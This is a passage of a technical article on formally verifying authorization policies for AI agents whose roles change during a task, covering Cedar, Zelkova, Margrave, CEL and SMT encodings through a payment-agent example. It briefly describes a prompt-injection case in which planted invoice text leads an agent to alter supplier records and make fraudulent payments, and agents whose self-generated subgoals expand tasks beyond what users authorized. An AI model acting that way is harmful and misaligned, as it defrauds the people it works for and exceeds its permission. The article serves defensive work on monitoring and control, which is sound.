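# Formally verifying authorization policies for agents whose roles change during a task

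## What is an authorization policy, and how does an agent's role change during a task?

An authorization policy is a set of rules that allow or deny each action requested by a person or program in a computer system. Organisations have written such policies for decades, mostly for human staff and for programs with one fixed job. These policies suit AI agents, which are language models that pursue a goal by calling software tools, less well because an agent's role can change during a task. The same agent may read invoices, then draft payments, then approve some of them, and each stage requires different permissions.

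Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement. For a policy, the requirement might be that nobody can approve a payment above a certain sum. A proof covers every possible request, including those no tester thought of. It is less clear how useful such a proof is once the agent changes role partway through its work.

### Requests, policies and monitors

Authorization begins after authentication, the step that establishes who is making a request. A request has four parts. The principal is the user, agent or service whose identity the system uses to judge the request. The action is what the principal wants to do, the resource is what it wants to act on, and the context is the remaining circumstances, such as the time of day or a sum of money. For example, "Agent 7 asks to approve payment 1042, for $3,200, at ten in the morning" is a complete request.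 *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014) uses the terms subject, operation, object and environment conditions for much the same parts.

A policy decision point evaluates a request against the rules and returns allow or deny. A separate policy enforcement point then lets the action through or stops it. For an agent, the enforcement point is a monitor outside the language model that checks each tool call before it runs. The model can move money only through a tool call, so the monitor checks every transfer regardless of what the model writes in its reasoning.

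This works only if every call passes through the monitor and the agent cannot tamper with it. The first condition is called complete mediation, a principle that goes back to Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Both conditions normally belong to the trusted base of a proof about the rules, meaning everything the proof assumes without checking. This is a significant assumption for agents, since *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of permission systems, found 11 that state their policies with some degree of formality and none that verifies the code enforcing them.

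Authorization policies usually deny a request when no rule applies to it. Cedar, a policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), follows this default and has two kinds of rule, permit and forbid. According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, a request is denied if any forbid rule matches it. Otherwise, it is allowed if at least one permit rule matches. The order of the rules therefore makes no difference, a new permit rule can only widen access, and a new forbid rule can only narrow it. Default denial also makes mistakes easier to find. If somebody forgets to write a permission, a user who cannot work will complain, whereas under default permission a forgotten prohibition might go unnoticed until money has been lost.

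### Roles and attributes

Role-based access control (RBAC) is the older way to organise permissions. *Role-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues, 1996) describes how administrators attach permissions to roles, rather than directly to users, and make users members of the appropriate roles. *Role Based Access Control*, a list of frequently asked questions, explains that a session can activate a subset of the roles assigned to the user. An agent may therefore be eligible for a role that is not currently active. From here on, an agent "holds" a role only while that role is active.

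Attribute-based access control (ABAC) computes permissions from recorded facts about the principal, the action, the resource and the situation. A role is one such fact, which is why Hu and colleagues treat RBAC as in some ways a special case of ABAC. Here is a rule about approving payments in each style:

```
Role-based:
  the role Approver carries the permission "approve payments"
  agent-7 is a member of Approver

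Attribute-based:
  allow "approve" on a payment
  when principal.roles contains Approver
   and payment.amount <= 5000
   and payment.supplier is in approved_suppliers
```

The limits in the second version come from a sample rule in *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), guidance on agents from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI. The original rule also requires a risk score below 70 and checks two roles. The agent must be an invoice agent, and the person it acts for must be an analyst in accounts payable. To enforce this rule with roles alone, an administrator would need a separate role for each combination of sum, supplier list and risk band. Hu and colleagues call this "role explosion". Attributes avoid it, but the decision then depends on data from several sources, so even a correct rule can give a wrong answer if the supplier list is out of date.

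Broad roles are a long-standing weakness, and agents make it worse. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a 2026 post from the US standards institute, notes that organisations still struggle to keep role-based entitlements narrow, and that an agent with wide access may try many routes to its goal, faster than any person could. The standard remedy is least privilege, which gives a principal only the permissions its present work requires. That set is hard to fix in advance for an agent whose next steps nobody can fully predict. One practical course is to start the agent with very few permissions and switch roles on and off as the work proceeds, so keeping permissions narrow tends to involve changing roles during the task.

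### How a role changes during a task

Here, a role change is any event during a task that gives the agent a role, removes one, or changes an attribute that its permissions depend on.

The most common cause of a role change may be that the work enters a new phase. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, give the example of a coding agent that moves from testing code on a local machine to pushing it to a shared repository. Its model, tools and settings stay bit-for-bit identical, but its next action has consequences that the previous ones did not. Moving from drafting a message to sending it is the same kind of change.

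Some evidence suggests that developers think in phases. For *FAVA*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected instruction files for coding agents from public software projects active in 2026. They found rules about order, such as not committing code before running the tests, in 90% of the projects, and nested conditions in over 40%. The files come only from coding projects. They are also requests to a model that no monitor has to enforce, so they are better evidence of what developers want than of what any system guarantees.

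A person's approval can also change an agent's role. In an example from the Coalition for Secure AI, an invoice-processing agent triggers low-value payments by itself, but larger ones need additional approval or a human in the loop. Once the approval is recorded, the monitor allows a call it would have blocked before. NIST warns against relying too heavily on approval, since people who see many requests learn to click "allow" without reading them.

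Agents also delegate. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) treats delegation as the main way agents receive permissions, both from people and from each other. It also points out that agents discover one another while running, so nobody can define the system's boundary at design time. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends narrowing permissions at each handover and rules out any that exceed those of the delegating principal. Delegation also complicates counting principals. If an agent drafts a payment and passes the approval to a sub-agent it controls, two principals are nominally involved, but their judgements are hardly independent.

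An attribute can change without any action by the agent. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, describes a trading agent that its operators tested under certain assumptions about volatility and liquidity. When a severe market disruption breaks those assumptions, the agent is no longer authorized to trade on its own and may be limited to, for example, making recommendations, even though its model, strategy and credentials have not changed.

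Revocation removes a permission outright, and it creates a timing problem. In another of Shajari's cases, the system authorizes an order and puts it in a queue. The agent's trading limit then falls, but a worker process still submits the order based on the earlier approval. The remedy is to check authorization again when the action takes effect. The Coalition for Secure AI also recommends that withdrawing one delegation should invalidate every delegation further down the chain.

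Shajari credits an earlier model, usage control, with the idea of continuing to re-evaluate a decision while attributes change. Zhang and Zhang list other events that can make an earlier grant outdated: a replaced model, a new tool, untrusted text that persists in the agent's memory, and a weakened monitor. An authorization rule can respond to such events only if something records them as attributes. The Coalition for Secure AI proposes recording the model's version and a fingerprint of the code, and blocking high-impact actions when a check of these attributes fails.

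### The request, the attributes and the policy text

Suppose the attribute-based rule above is in force and an agent holding Approver asks to approve a payment of $4,000 to a listed supplier. The monitor allows it. The monitor could deny the agent's next attempt for at least three reasons. The agent might ask to approve $6,000, so that only the request is different. Someone might remove the supplier from the approved list, so that the same request fails because a stored attribute has changed. Or an administrator might change the policy text by lowering the rule's limit to $3,000.

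These events affect verification very differently. A proof that covers all requests already covers the $6,000 one. A new policy text needs a new proof, which can be run when the edit is reviewed. When an attribute changes, the policy text stays the same and the proof still applies to it, but other parts of the system determine which attribute values occur and in what order. These include the rules for granting roles, the supplier database, and an administrator's decision to suspend an agent. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask in the NIST draft *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* whether authorization policies can be "dynamically updated when an agent context changes". That could mean new rules or new attribute values under the old rules, and only new rules make an existing proof obsolete.

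An agent can exceed its authorization even when neither the attributes nor the text change. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes agents whose planning gradually expands the task beyond what the user authorized, while a check on each separate call accepts every step. A rule that evaluates one request at a time can't detect this problem because it arises from the series of requests.

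### Invariants and solvers

An invariant is a statement that must hold in every case. To prove one about a policy, an analyst usually looks for a case that breaks it. This is a satisfiability problem, which means checking whether any values of the unknowns make a given formula true. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver checks this for formulas that combine true-or-false conditions with numbers, strings and similar data. It either finds such values or proves that none exist, though it may run out of time on hard formulas.

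The AWS page on Cedar offers a small real case. The stated requirement is that refunds be "limited to $500 or less", and the sample rule permits a refund when the amount is less than 500. Does the rule ever let through a refund that is too large? The question takes two lines:

```
amount < 500        (the rule permits the refund)
amount > 500        (the requirement excludes it)
```

No number satisfies both conditions, so the formula is unsatisfiable, which proves that the rule permits no refund above $500. The opposite question is whether the rule refuses anything that the requirement permits.

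```
amount <= 500       (the requirement permits the refund)
not (amount < 500)  (the rule does not)
```

This time there is a solution, exactly $500. This is a counterexample, a specific case in which the statement fails. The mistake is harmless because it leads to a refusal, but a tester who tried only $499 and $501 would have missed it.

In the refund example, the formula describes a violation, so a satisfiable formula means that a violation is possible. Some systems instead encode the conditions for compliance, including FAVA, which Zhang and colleagues built around the SMT solver Z3. For example, if the agent has permission to commit code, then an earlier step must have recorded that the tests passed. In FAVA, a satisfiable formula means that the permissions the action needs are compatible with the policy. If the formula is unsatisfiable, FAVA blocks the action and returns a trace of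 the violating path. FAVA also runs its solver during the task, on a record of what has happened so far, whereas the check in the refund example runs once, covering all amounts, before anyone makes a request.

### The payment agent

Payments are an obvious use for proofs. The Coalition for Secure AI describes one failure in which an attacker plants instructions in the input of an invoice agent with broad write access, and the agent then alters supplier records and initiates fraudulent payments. The traditional safeguard is separation of duties, which requires different principals to carry out two sensitive steps.

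Consider, then, an agent that works with three roles. It always holds Reader, which lets it read invoices and payments. It may take Preparer if it is not Approver at the time, and it may take Approver if it is not Preparer. It may drop either of these two at any moment. In full, the rules are:

```
permit read     when the principal holds Reader
permit draft    when the principal holds Preparer
permit approve  when the principal holds Approver
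forbid approve  when the principal holds Preparer

permit taking Preparer  when the principal does not hold Approver
permit taking Approver  when the principal does not hold Preparer
permit dropping Preparer or Approver  always
```

The first four rules concern payments and the last three concern the roles themselves. Taking a role is therefore an action that the monitor allows or denies, like any other. The forbid rule applies to anyone who holds Preparer, however they got it. For simplicity, the example assumes that roles change one at a time and that the monitor always has the current roles, so delays like those in Shajari's queue do not arise.

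The owner of the system wants three invariants:

- (A) No approval is allowed while the caller holds Preparer.
- (B) No agent holds Preparer and Approver together.
- (C) No agent approves a payment it drafted.

A fixed ceiling on the agent's authority would not guarantee the three invariants. Zhang and Zhang prove that, if the monitor sees every protected action and correctly bounds its effects, an agent can never exceed a ceiling that the user set at the start, however the agent changes. But this agent's ceiling has to include both drafting and approving, because each is legitimate at some point in its work. The invariants concern combinations. (A) can be checked from one request and the caller's roles. (B) concerns the roles an agent has at one moment, whether or not it requests anything. (C) connects two actions on the same payment, possibly hours apart, with any number of role changes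 in between.

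## How can a solver check a permission rule against every possible request?

The refund example had one unknown, the amount. To check a whole policy, a solver treats every part of a request as an unknown, including the action, the principal's roles and the supplier's name, so that one search covers all requests.

### From rules to a formula

The first step is to write each rule as a formula that is true of exactly the requests the rule matches. The earlier attribute-based rule for approving payments becomes:

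```
action = approve
and approver
and amount <= 5000
and supplier in approved_suppliers
```

Here `approver` is a true-or-false unknown that stands for "the principal holds Approver". The second step joins the rules together. With default denial and overriding forbid rules, as in Cedar, the result is:

```
Allowed = (permit_1 or permit_2 or ...)
          and not (forbid_1 or forbid_2 or ...)
```

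*Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, by Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, uses this formula for Amazon's cloud policies, whose rules are "allow" and "deny" statements. Within a statement, the formula joins the items in each list of principals, actions or resources with "or", and joins the conditions with "and".

The third step is to write a formula for violating the invariant and ask the solver for a request that satisfies both that formula and `Allowed`. As before, any request it finds is a counterexample, and the answer "unsatisfiable" proves the invariant.

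Anyone can check a counterexample by putting its values back into the rules and seeing whether the policy allows the request. Users must trust an "unsatisfiable" answer unless the solver also outputs a proof that a second program can check, so the solver is usually part of the trusted base.

### Proving invariant (A) for the payment agent

The payment agent's policy has a true-or-false unknown for each of its three roles, `reader`, `preparer` and `approver`. The action is one of seven: reading, drafting, approving, and taking or dropping either of the two changeable roles.

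```
Permits = (action = read     and reader)
       or (action = draft    and preparer)
       or (action = approve  and approver)
       or (action = take_Preparer and not approver)
       or (action = take_Approver and not preparer)
       or  action = drop_Preparer
       or  action = drop_Approver

Forbids = (action = approve and preparer)

Allowed = Permits and not Forbids
```

A violation of (A) is an allowed request with `action = approve and preparer`, so the solver receives this query:

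```
Permits
and not (action = approve and preparer)
and     (action = approve and preparer)
```

The last two lines contradict each other, so no values can satisfy the query, whatever `Permits` contains. That proves (A).

The proof of (A) doesn't use the permit rules, so an administrator can add any number of them and (A) will still hold as long as the forbid rule stays. The proof also covers an agent that holds both Preparer and Approver, so (A) does not depend on (B), the invariant that no agent ever holds both. With seven actions and eight combinations of roles, there are only 56 cases, which a person could check by hand. Once the rules mention amounts and supplier names, there are too many cases for that, but the solver's query hardly changes.

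Suppose someone deletes the forbid rule. The second line of the query disappears, and the solver finds a solution:

```
action = approve,  preparer = true,  approver = true
```

This may not be a real problem, because the rules for taking roles are meant to stop an agent from ever holding both, while the solver treats the roles as unknowns that can take any combination of values. Adding the assumption `not (preparer and approver)` would make the query unsatisfiable again, but the proof of (A) would then depend on (B), which this query does not establish. To establish (B), the analyst has to search over sequences of role changes rather than single requests.

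### Comparing two policies

Proving an invariant requires somebody to think of it first. Policy comparison requires less. Given an old and a new version of a policy, the solver looks for a request that the new one allows and the old one denies:

```
Allowed_new and not Allowed_old
```

If the solver finds no request that the new policy allows and the old one denies, the new policy is at most as permissive as the old one. Swapping the two policies in the query shows whether the edit removed any permissions. The two queries have four possible outcomes, which Backes and colleagues label less permissive, more permissive, equivalent and incomparable.

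Imagine that an administrator tidies up the payment agent's policy by deleting the forbid rule and moving its condition into the permit rule, which now allows approval "when the principal holds Approver and does not hold Preparer". For approvals, both versions come down to `approver and not preparer`, and nothing else has changed. The solver finds no difference in either direction, so the edit is safe. Later, a colleague adds a rule that lets anyone holding a new role, Supervisor, approve payments. What this rule does depends on which version it joins:

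```
original version:  (approver or supervisor) and not preparer
tidied version:    (approver and not preparer) or supervisor
```

Under the tidied version, an agent that holds Preparer and Supervisor can approve payments, which breaks (A). Two equivalent policies can therefore stop being equivalent after the same edit to both. That is a reason to run the checks after every change to the text, and to keep important prohibitions as separate forbid rules.

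Comparing the tidied policy before and after the colleague's edit might not expose the mistake, because the edit is supposed to allow some new approvals and the solver might return one of those as its example. The reviewer needs either a full summary of the newly allowed requests or a direct check of (A).

A comparison can also check a requirement if somebody writes the requirement as a policy. Backes and colleagues give the example of a university that wants files read only from its own network. Its administrator writes a boundary policy that permits reading files only from that network and permits every other action without restriction. The requirement holds if the real policy is no more permissive than this boundary. The administrator doesn't have to learn a separate logical notation.

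Developers of agent systems have started to use these comparisons. *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) gives "decidable policy comparison" as one reason for adopting Cedar in OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for AI agents. A comparison is decidable if some procedure always ends with the right yes or no answer. *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, 2026) applies formal methods to permission changes in long-running agents, beginning with a containment query, which checks whether one set of permissions lies inside another.

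### Margrave

The idea is about twenty years old. *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) presents Margrave, a tool for policies written in XACML, a standard policy language. Margrave uses decision diagrams instead of an SMT solver. A decision diagram is a graph in which each internal node tests one true-or-false variable, such as "role = Student", and each path ends in a decision of permit, deny or not applicable.

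Their main example is a university's grading policy, which must never let one person both assign and receive final grades. Margrave found that a person who was both a student and a member of the faculty could do both. Fisler and colleagues fixed this by adding an assumption that nobody holds both roles, which they call an environment constraint. Adding (B) to the query for the payment agent makes the same kind of assumption. The constraint holds only if the system that assigns roles never gives one person both.

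They then added teaching assistants to the policy and deliberately made a mistake, giving them all the rights of faculty. Margrave compared the two versions and listed eight kinds of request that only the new one permitted. Four involved final grades, which the change was not supposed to affect. An administrator who read this list carefully could have caught the error without having written down any invariant, but this method depends on the list being short enough to read.

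Margrave was also tested on the policy of Continue, a working program for managing conference submissions. The policy needed 50 variables. Verifying each of twelve properties took less than a millisecond, and comparing two versions of the policy took 2 milliseconds. Some of the errors the checks reported came from the model of the program, while others looked like real bugs.

Margrave supported only part of XACML. It left out different data types and complex conditions, so it could not check a rule such as `amount <= 5000`. SMT solvers can reason about numbers and strings directly, and checking cloud policies requires both.

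### Zelkova and Amazon's cloud policies

Zelkova, which Backes and colleagues described in 2018, checks access policies at Amazon Web Services. It translates a policy into a formula over the principal, action, resource and any conditions, and passes the formula to several SMT solvers.

The Zelkova paper compares two policies for a folder of course files. Policy X lets students read the exam and lets teaching assistants read both the exam and the answers. Policy Y lets everybody read everything in the folder, except that students cannot read the answers. Zelkova confirms that Y allows everything X allows. X does not allow everything Y allows, because Y's author blocked only students from the answers and overlooked strangers, who can still read them.

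Most of the difficulty lies in strings. Amazon's policies identify principals, actions and resources by text, and the text may contain wildcards: `*` stands for any number of characters and `?` for exactly one. Zelkova translates simple patterns into conditions on the beginning, middle and end of a string:

```
cs2*/Exam*   becomes   starts with "cs2"  and  contains "/Exam"
ab*bc        becomes   starts with "ab"   and  ends with "bc"
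                       and is not "abc"
```

The second pattern needs the exception because "abc" starts with "ab" and ends with "bc" but does not match `ab*bc`, since the two pieces share the "b". This method works for up to two `*` wildcards. It fails for `a*b*c*d` because requiring the string to contain "b" and "c" does not require them to appear in that order. For such patterns, and for any pattern with `?`, Zelkova uses regular expressions, a more powerful notation for sets of strings that takes solvers longer to process.

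Zelkova represents a network address as a sequence of bits and compares only the bits the rule marks as significant. A solver can then prove, for example, that every address in the range 11.22.33.0/24 also belongs to 11.22.0.0/16, so a rule for the first range is stricter than the same rule for the second.

Missing information causes less obvious errors. Backes and colleagues compare two policies for a message queue that should accept messages from only one source. The conditions look almost identical in the policy language, but their formulas differ:

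```
first policy:    source_exists and source = mytopic
second policy:   if source_exists then source = mytopic
```

A request that gives no source satisfies the second condition, so anyone can write to the queue. Zelkova correctly marks only the second policy as open to the world. The payment agent's rules could contain the same error. A rule requiring a payment's risk score, if it has one, to be below 70 would allow every payment that nobody has scored.

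Zelkova's built-in checks include one for public access, which customers can use without writing a property. Amazon's storage service uses the result to label each storage area "Public" or "Not Public". *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (2024) sets out the exact definition of "public" that Amazon uses. The analysis extracts the trusted entities that a policy refers to, such as particular accounts, networks or users, which should be limited in number. If the policy grants access to anyone else, for instance through a careless wildcard, it counts as public. IP address ranges make this harder because treating each address as a separate trusted entity can make a policy look public.

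In 2018, the tool returned a verdict but not the request that justified it. The owner of a long policy who got "false" knew something was wrong but still had to find the problem. Backes and colleagues listed returning the concrete request as future work.

### When several policies apply at once

Zelkova analyses a single policy, but a request in Amazon's cloud may depend on several: one attached to the principal, one attached to the resource, and further limits set by the organisation. This would often be the case for an agent that works across company boundaries. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) formalises how these policies combine and describes IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer, a tool built on top of Zelkova.

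Their example shows why separate results are not enough. A role called Ace belongs to account 111 and wants to read from a storage area called Photo, which belongs to account 222. Because the two accounts differ, both sides have to agree. Consider two of their cases:

- Ace's own policy permits the read, but Photo has no policy. Amazon denies the request.
- Ace's own policy permits the read, and Photo's policy grants access to account 111 without mentioning Ace. Amazon allows the request, because account 111 has passed its access on to Ace.

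If Zelkova analyses each policy on its own with Ace as the principal, the results are the same in both cases: Ace's policy allows the request and Photo's does not. The correct decisions differ between the two cases, so no rule for combining the results can be right in both.

Barnett and colleagues solve this by evaluating Photo's policy twice, once with Ace as the principal and once with the account that may have delegated to Ace:

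```
Allowed = Ace_policy(Ace)
          and (Photo_policy(Ace) or Photo_policy(account 111))
```

An explicit deny in any of these evaluations overrides the rest. The tool also handles longer chains of delegation, in which access passes through several principals. That makes it relevant to agents that receive their permissions from other agents, although the research did not cover agents.

A formula like this is useful only if it matches the real authorization engine. The team generated about 1,500 test cases to cover the combinations of policy types and of what each policy might decide. The formal model and the engine agreed on all of them. A third program, written from Amazon's public documentation, missed two unusual cases, and Amazon corrected the documentation. These tests are good evidence that the formula matches the engine, but they don't prove it, and they depend on Zelkova modeling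 each single policy correctly. The match therefore remains part of the trusted base.

Before changing organisation-wide limits, one team at Amazon uses the tool to check that the new limits allow nothing that should stay forbidden and don't block permissions that applications need. Another service checks whether its automation will have every permission it needs before it starts work in a customer's account. An operator could check an agent's planned steps in the same way, so that the agent doesn't stop halfway through with a draft payment it can't submit.

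### Google's framework for CEL

In August 2026 Google released a verification framework for its Common Expression Language (CEL), a small language for writing conditions. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) presents the framework as a safeguard for policies that AI agents write or rewrite. Such a policy may pass all the existing tests and still fail on inputs the tests left out.

The framework uses the solver Z3 and offers three kinds of check. An equivalence check asks whether two expressions always give the same result. In Google's example, a policy allows ports 80 and 443 (a port is a numbered connection point on a computer) in production only, and an agent shortens the expression:

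```
original:   (is_prod and port = 80) or (is_prod and port = 443)
shortened:   is_prod and port = 80  or  port = 443
```

CEL evaluates "and" before "or", so the shortened version allows port 443 everywhere. The solver finds the difference and returns a case outside production.

A validity check tests whether an expression is true for all inputs. For example, if an engineer checks the assumption that every port is either above 1024 or at most 80, the solver returns port 81 as a counterexample.

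The third kind proves invariants, each written as assumptions and an assertion. In Google's example, a policy controls which software is admitted to a production system. The assumptions are that a request has no approval and does not come from an administrator, and the assertion is that the policy rejects it. However, the first rule admits any privileged software bound for production, so the solver returns such a request as a counterexample. Unlike Cedar's rules, this policy's rules are tried in order, so the formula for each later rule must also require that no earlier rule matched.

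An analysis is sound if every invariant it reports as holding does hold in the model, and complete if every violation it reports is possible in the model. Google promises completeness. When a suspected violation depends on a custom function that the framework cannot translate, the framework reports "Inconclusive" rather than "Violated".

It is less clear whether the framework is sound, because it examines nested data, such as lists inside lists, only to a depth that the user sets. Backes and colleagues criticise an earlier tool for XACML for having this kind of limit, since the analysis can miss violations beyond it. Google does not explain whether "Verified" covers structures deeper than the limit. The limit does not affect rules about ports and amounts, but it could affect a rule that inspects an agent's whole chain of delegations, if the chain is stored as nested data.

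### Where solvers run out of time

Wildcards make the general problem very hard. Backes and colleagues note that comparing Amazon's policies is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input. Every known method for such problems takes exponential time in the worst case.

Even a tiny query can cause trouble. In 2018, neither Z3 nor another leading solver, CVC4, could answer this one:

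```
Is there a string that matches  ab*b*b*b  but not  a*b*b*b ?
```

A person can see that the answer is no. Any string that matches the first pattern starts with "ab", has at least two more b's and then ends with another b. The first `*` in the second pattern can absorb the extra b, so the string matches that pattern too. The two solvers, however, use methods designed for a more general class of string problems, and a small change in how a query is written can make them search forever instead of answering quickly.

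Amazon responded by running several solvers in parallel and taking the first answer. It also built its own solver, Z3Automata, which converts regular expressions into finite automata, simple machines that read a string one character at a time. In a sample of a million satisfiable queries, Z3 was fastest 959,543 times, CVC4 39,932 times and Z3Automata 525 times. Z3Automata is still useful because those 525 often include queries that the other two never finish, and with millions of queries a day, even rare failures affect someone.

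Typical policies are much easier to check than the worst case. Backes and colleagues found that Zelkova answered 99% of a million randomly selected policy questions within 160 milliseconds. At the time, it was handling between a few million and tens of millions of calls a day. Within five years of its launch, it was processing over a billion SMT queries a day, Dunham reports in *Zelkova*, a talk on running the service. The two daily figures are not directly comparable, since a single call can produce several solver queries, but the method clearly works on an industrial scale.

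Larger sets of policies add some delay. Barnett and colleagues report a median of 182 milliseconds over a million requests to their tool, with 99% finished within 349 milliseconds. The tool saves time by reusing formulas for policies it has already translated and by leaving out statements that cannot apply to the principal. On 3,819 requests from a security tool that had its own method of combining policies, Barnett's tool gave the same results as that method and took about 100 milliseconds longer on average. The security team switched anyway, partly because the new model had been tested against the real engine.

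All these figures come from Amazon's own policies and customers, so they are weak evidence about policies that agents write, which might contain stranger patterns than a person would choose.

If no solver finishes in time, Zelkova returns "unknown". The analysis stays sound because "unknown" makes no claim about the policy, but somebody still has to decide what to do. Rejecting the policy is the cautious choice, though it will sometimes block a harmless edit. During a policy review, an engineer can simplify the wildcards and try again.

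The monitor that checks an agent's tool calls normally doesn't need a solver, because it has one concrete request with known attributes and only has to evaluate the rules. Amazon's engine makes about a billion such decisions per second, according to Barnett and colleagues. A system that calls a solver during the task, as FAVA does, can tolerate less delay than a policy review can. It needs a time limit for each call and a rule for what to do when a call exceeds it, and for a payment the safe rule is to refuse.

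## What must a policy language give up so that its rules can be fully analysed?

According to *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026), Zelkova's translation of Amazon's cloud policies is sound but not complete, so Zelkova can report a violation that could never happen. A team at Amazon Web Services designed Cedar to avoid this problem. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) explains how they chose the language's features so that its translation into solver formulas would be sound, complete and decidable, and says that no earlier authorization language had all three properties. In exchange, Cedar cannot express some rules that other languages can.

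### Rules, schema and hierarchy

Besides its effect, permit or forbid, a Cedar rule has a scope, which restricts the principal, action and resource, and optional conditions on attributes. In Cedar, the payment agent's two rules about approval look like this, with a limit on the sum added:

```
permit (
  principal in Role::"Approver",
  action == Action::"approve",
  resource
) when { resource.amount <= 5000 };

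forbid (
  principal in Role::"Preparer",
  action == Action::"approve",
  resource
);
```

Principals, actions and resources are entities, which are objects with a type and a name. `Role::"Approver"` is the entity of type Role named Approver. An entity can have parents, and these links form the entity hierarchy, which must not contain cycles. The test `principal in Role::"Approver"` is true if that role is anywhere above the principal in the hierarchy. A role change therefore adds or removes a link in the data that the application passes to Cedar.

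A schema lists the types of entity, their attributes and the requests that make sense:

```
entity Role;
entity Agent in [Role];
entity Payment { amount: Long, risk_score?: Long };
action approve appliesTo { principal: [Agent], resource: [Payment] };
```

`Long` is a 64-bit whole number, and the question mark means that a payment may lack a risk score. Before a policy goes into use, a program called the validator can check it against the schema. The validator rejects rules that misspell an attribute or compare a number with a role. It also rejects rules that read an optional attribute without first testing whether it exists, so the condition `resource.risk_score < 70` fails on its own. Both of these pass:

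```
resource has risk_score && resource.risk_score < 70

if resource has risk_score then resource.risk_score < 70 else true
```

Like the risk-score rule discussed earlier, the second version still lets unscored payments through. The validator requires the policy author to specify what happens when a score is missing, but checking whether that choice is right takes a solver query.

### What Cedar leaves out

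Cedar has no general loops, and its rules can't change data or perform input or output. It has a `like` operator with the `*` wildcard instead of regular expressions. A rule can test whether something belongs to a set or lies below an entity in the hierarchy, but it can't search a collection for items that meet some other condition.

Loops are a problem because they can run any number of times, while a formula has a fixed length. A translator would have to cut each loop off after some number of iterations, and the analysis would miss any violation that takes more iterations to occur. Cedar avoids this problem because each rule is a single expression of fixed size. The translator replaces each operator with a corresponding solver operator, and the resulting formula covers every way the rule can evaluate.

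If a policy language allowed mutable state, one rule could change a value that another rule reads. The order of evaluation would then matter, and the formula would have to account for how the data changes under each possible order. Cedar's rules only read data, so the `Allowed` formula used for the payment agent is enough.

A policy language that allows general computation cannot be fully analysed, because no procedure can always decide whether two programs in a general-purpose language behave identically. Any tool that compares such programs must sometimes give a wrong answer or no answer.

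The schema also gives each attribute one type, which determines whether the translator declares an unknown number, string or set. Whole numbers become 64-bit values in the formula, as they are in the real engine, so the analysis includes sums too large to store. The schema also fixes how deeply records nest, so Cedar doesn't need a depth limit like the one in Google's framework for CEL.

A decidable analysis can still take too long to be practical. For example, Cedar's `like` patterns may produce the kind of string problems that slowed Zelkova's solvers.

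### Encoding the hierarchy without quantifiers

The hierarchy was the hardest part to encode. The translator gives the solver an unknown function, called `above`, that maps each entity to the set of all entities above it. The test `principal in Role::"Approver"` then checks whether Approver belongs to `above(principal)`. Because the set includes ancestors at every level, the formula doesn't have to follow a chain of parents.

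If the function can be anything, the solver may produce impossible hierarchies. Cutler and colleagues give the example of a rule that requires team A to be in team B and team B to be in team A. No real hierarchy satisfies this rule, because the two memberships would form a cycle. But the solver can choose a function that puts each team in the other, and the analysis then reports a false alarm.

The obvious solution is to state the laws of a hierarchy for all entities:

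```
for every x:       x is not in above(x)
for every x, y:    if y is in above(x), then above(y) is a subset of above(x)
```

The phrase "for every" is a quantifier, and here quantifiers make the problem undecidable. In practice, the solver times out or returns "unknown".

Cutler and colleagues avoid quantifiers by observing that a rule without loops can look at only a finite number of entities. They call these the rule's footprint, and the translator finds them by collecting every expression in the rule that refers to an entity. It then states the laws for those entities alone. For the two teams, this gives:

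```
A is not in above(A)
B is not in above(B)
if B is in above(A), then above(B) is a subset of above(A)
if A is in above(B), then above(A) is a subset of above(B)
```

Now suppose each team is above the other. Since B is in `above(A)`, everything above B is also above A. A is above B, so A must be above A, which contradicts the first line. The false alarm disappears, and the formula contains no quantifier.

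Every real hierarchy obeys these laws, so adding them can't hide a real violation, and the analysis stays sound. Completeness is harder to prove because the solver can still return an answer with cycles among entities outside the footprint, and the proof must show that such an answer corresponds to a real violation.

### What the Lean proofs cover

Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, describe a model of Cedar's evaluator, authorizer and validator written in Lean, a programming language in which developers can also write proofs that a computer checks. They proved that a request is allowed only if a permit rule matches, and is always denied if a forbid rule matches. They also proved that the order of the rules never affects the decision, that every function in the model terminates, and that policies approved by the validator never cause type errors. Another proof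 covers a shortcut that evaluates only the rules relevant to a request.

The engine that customers run is a separate Rust program, which the team tests rather than proves correct. Each day, a testing tool generates millions of random policies, data sets and requests, runs them through both the Lean model and the Rust program, and reports any differences in the results. The proofs exposed four bugs in the validator, and testing found 21 more in various components. Six of those 21 were found by testing the parser, which reads the policy text and has no Lean model. A parser bug could make the engine enforce a different rule from the one the administrator wrote and the solver checked.

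Disselkoen and colleagues considered running the Lean code in production, but Lean has few experienced developers and compiles to C, which is prone to memory errors. Tools for proving Rust programs correct could not yet handle enough of the language. Their compromise seems reasonable for a small engine with a simple model, but the match between model and engine is part of the trusted base. AWS's announcement of the open-source analysis tools, *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, says that results "exactly match" behaviour in production, but the proofs establish this only for the model.

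### When a forbid rule fails

The validator can't prevent some errors, such as a sum exceeding the largest 64-bit number or a rule referring to an entity that is missing from the data. When evaluating a rule causes an error, Cedar ignores that rule and decides using the others. Ignoring a permit rule is safe because it can only lead to a denial, but ignoring a forbid rule can let through a request that the rule would have blocked.

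Suppose the payment agent's owner wants the amount and the fee together to stay within $5,000:

```
permit approve  when amount <= 5000
forbid approve  when amount + fee > 5000
```

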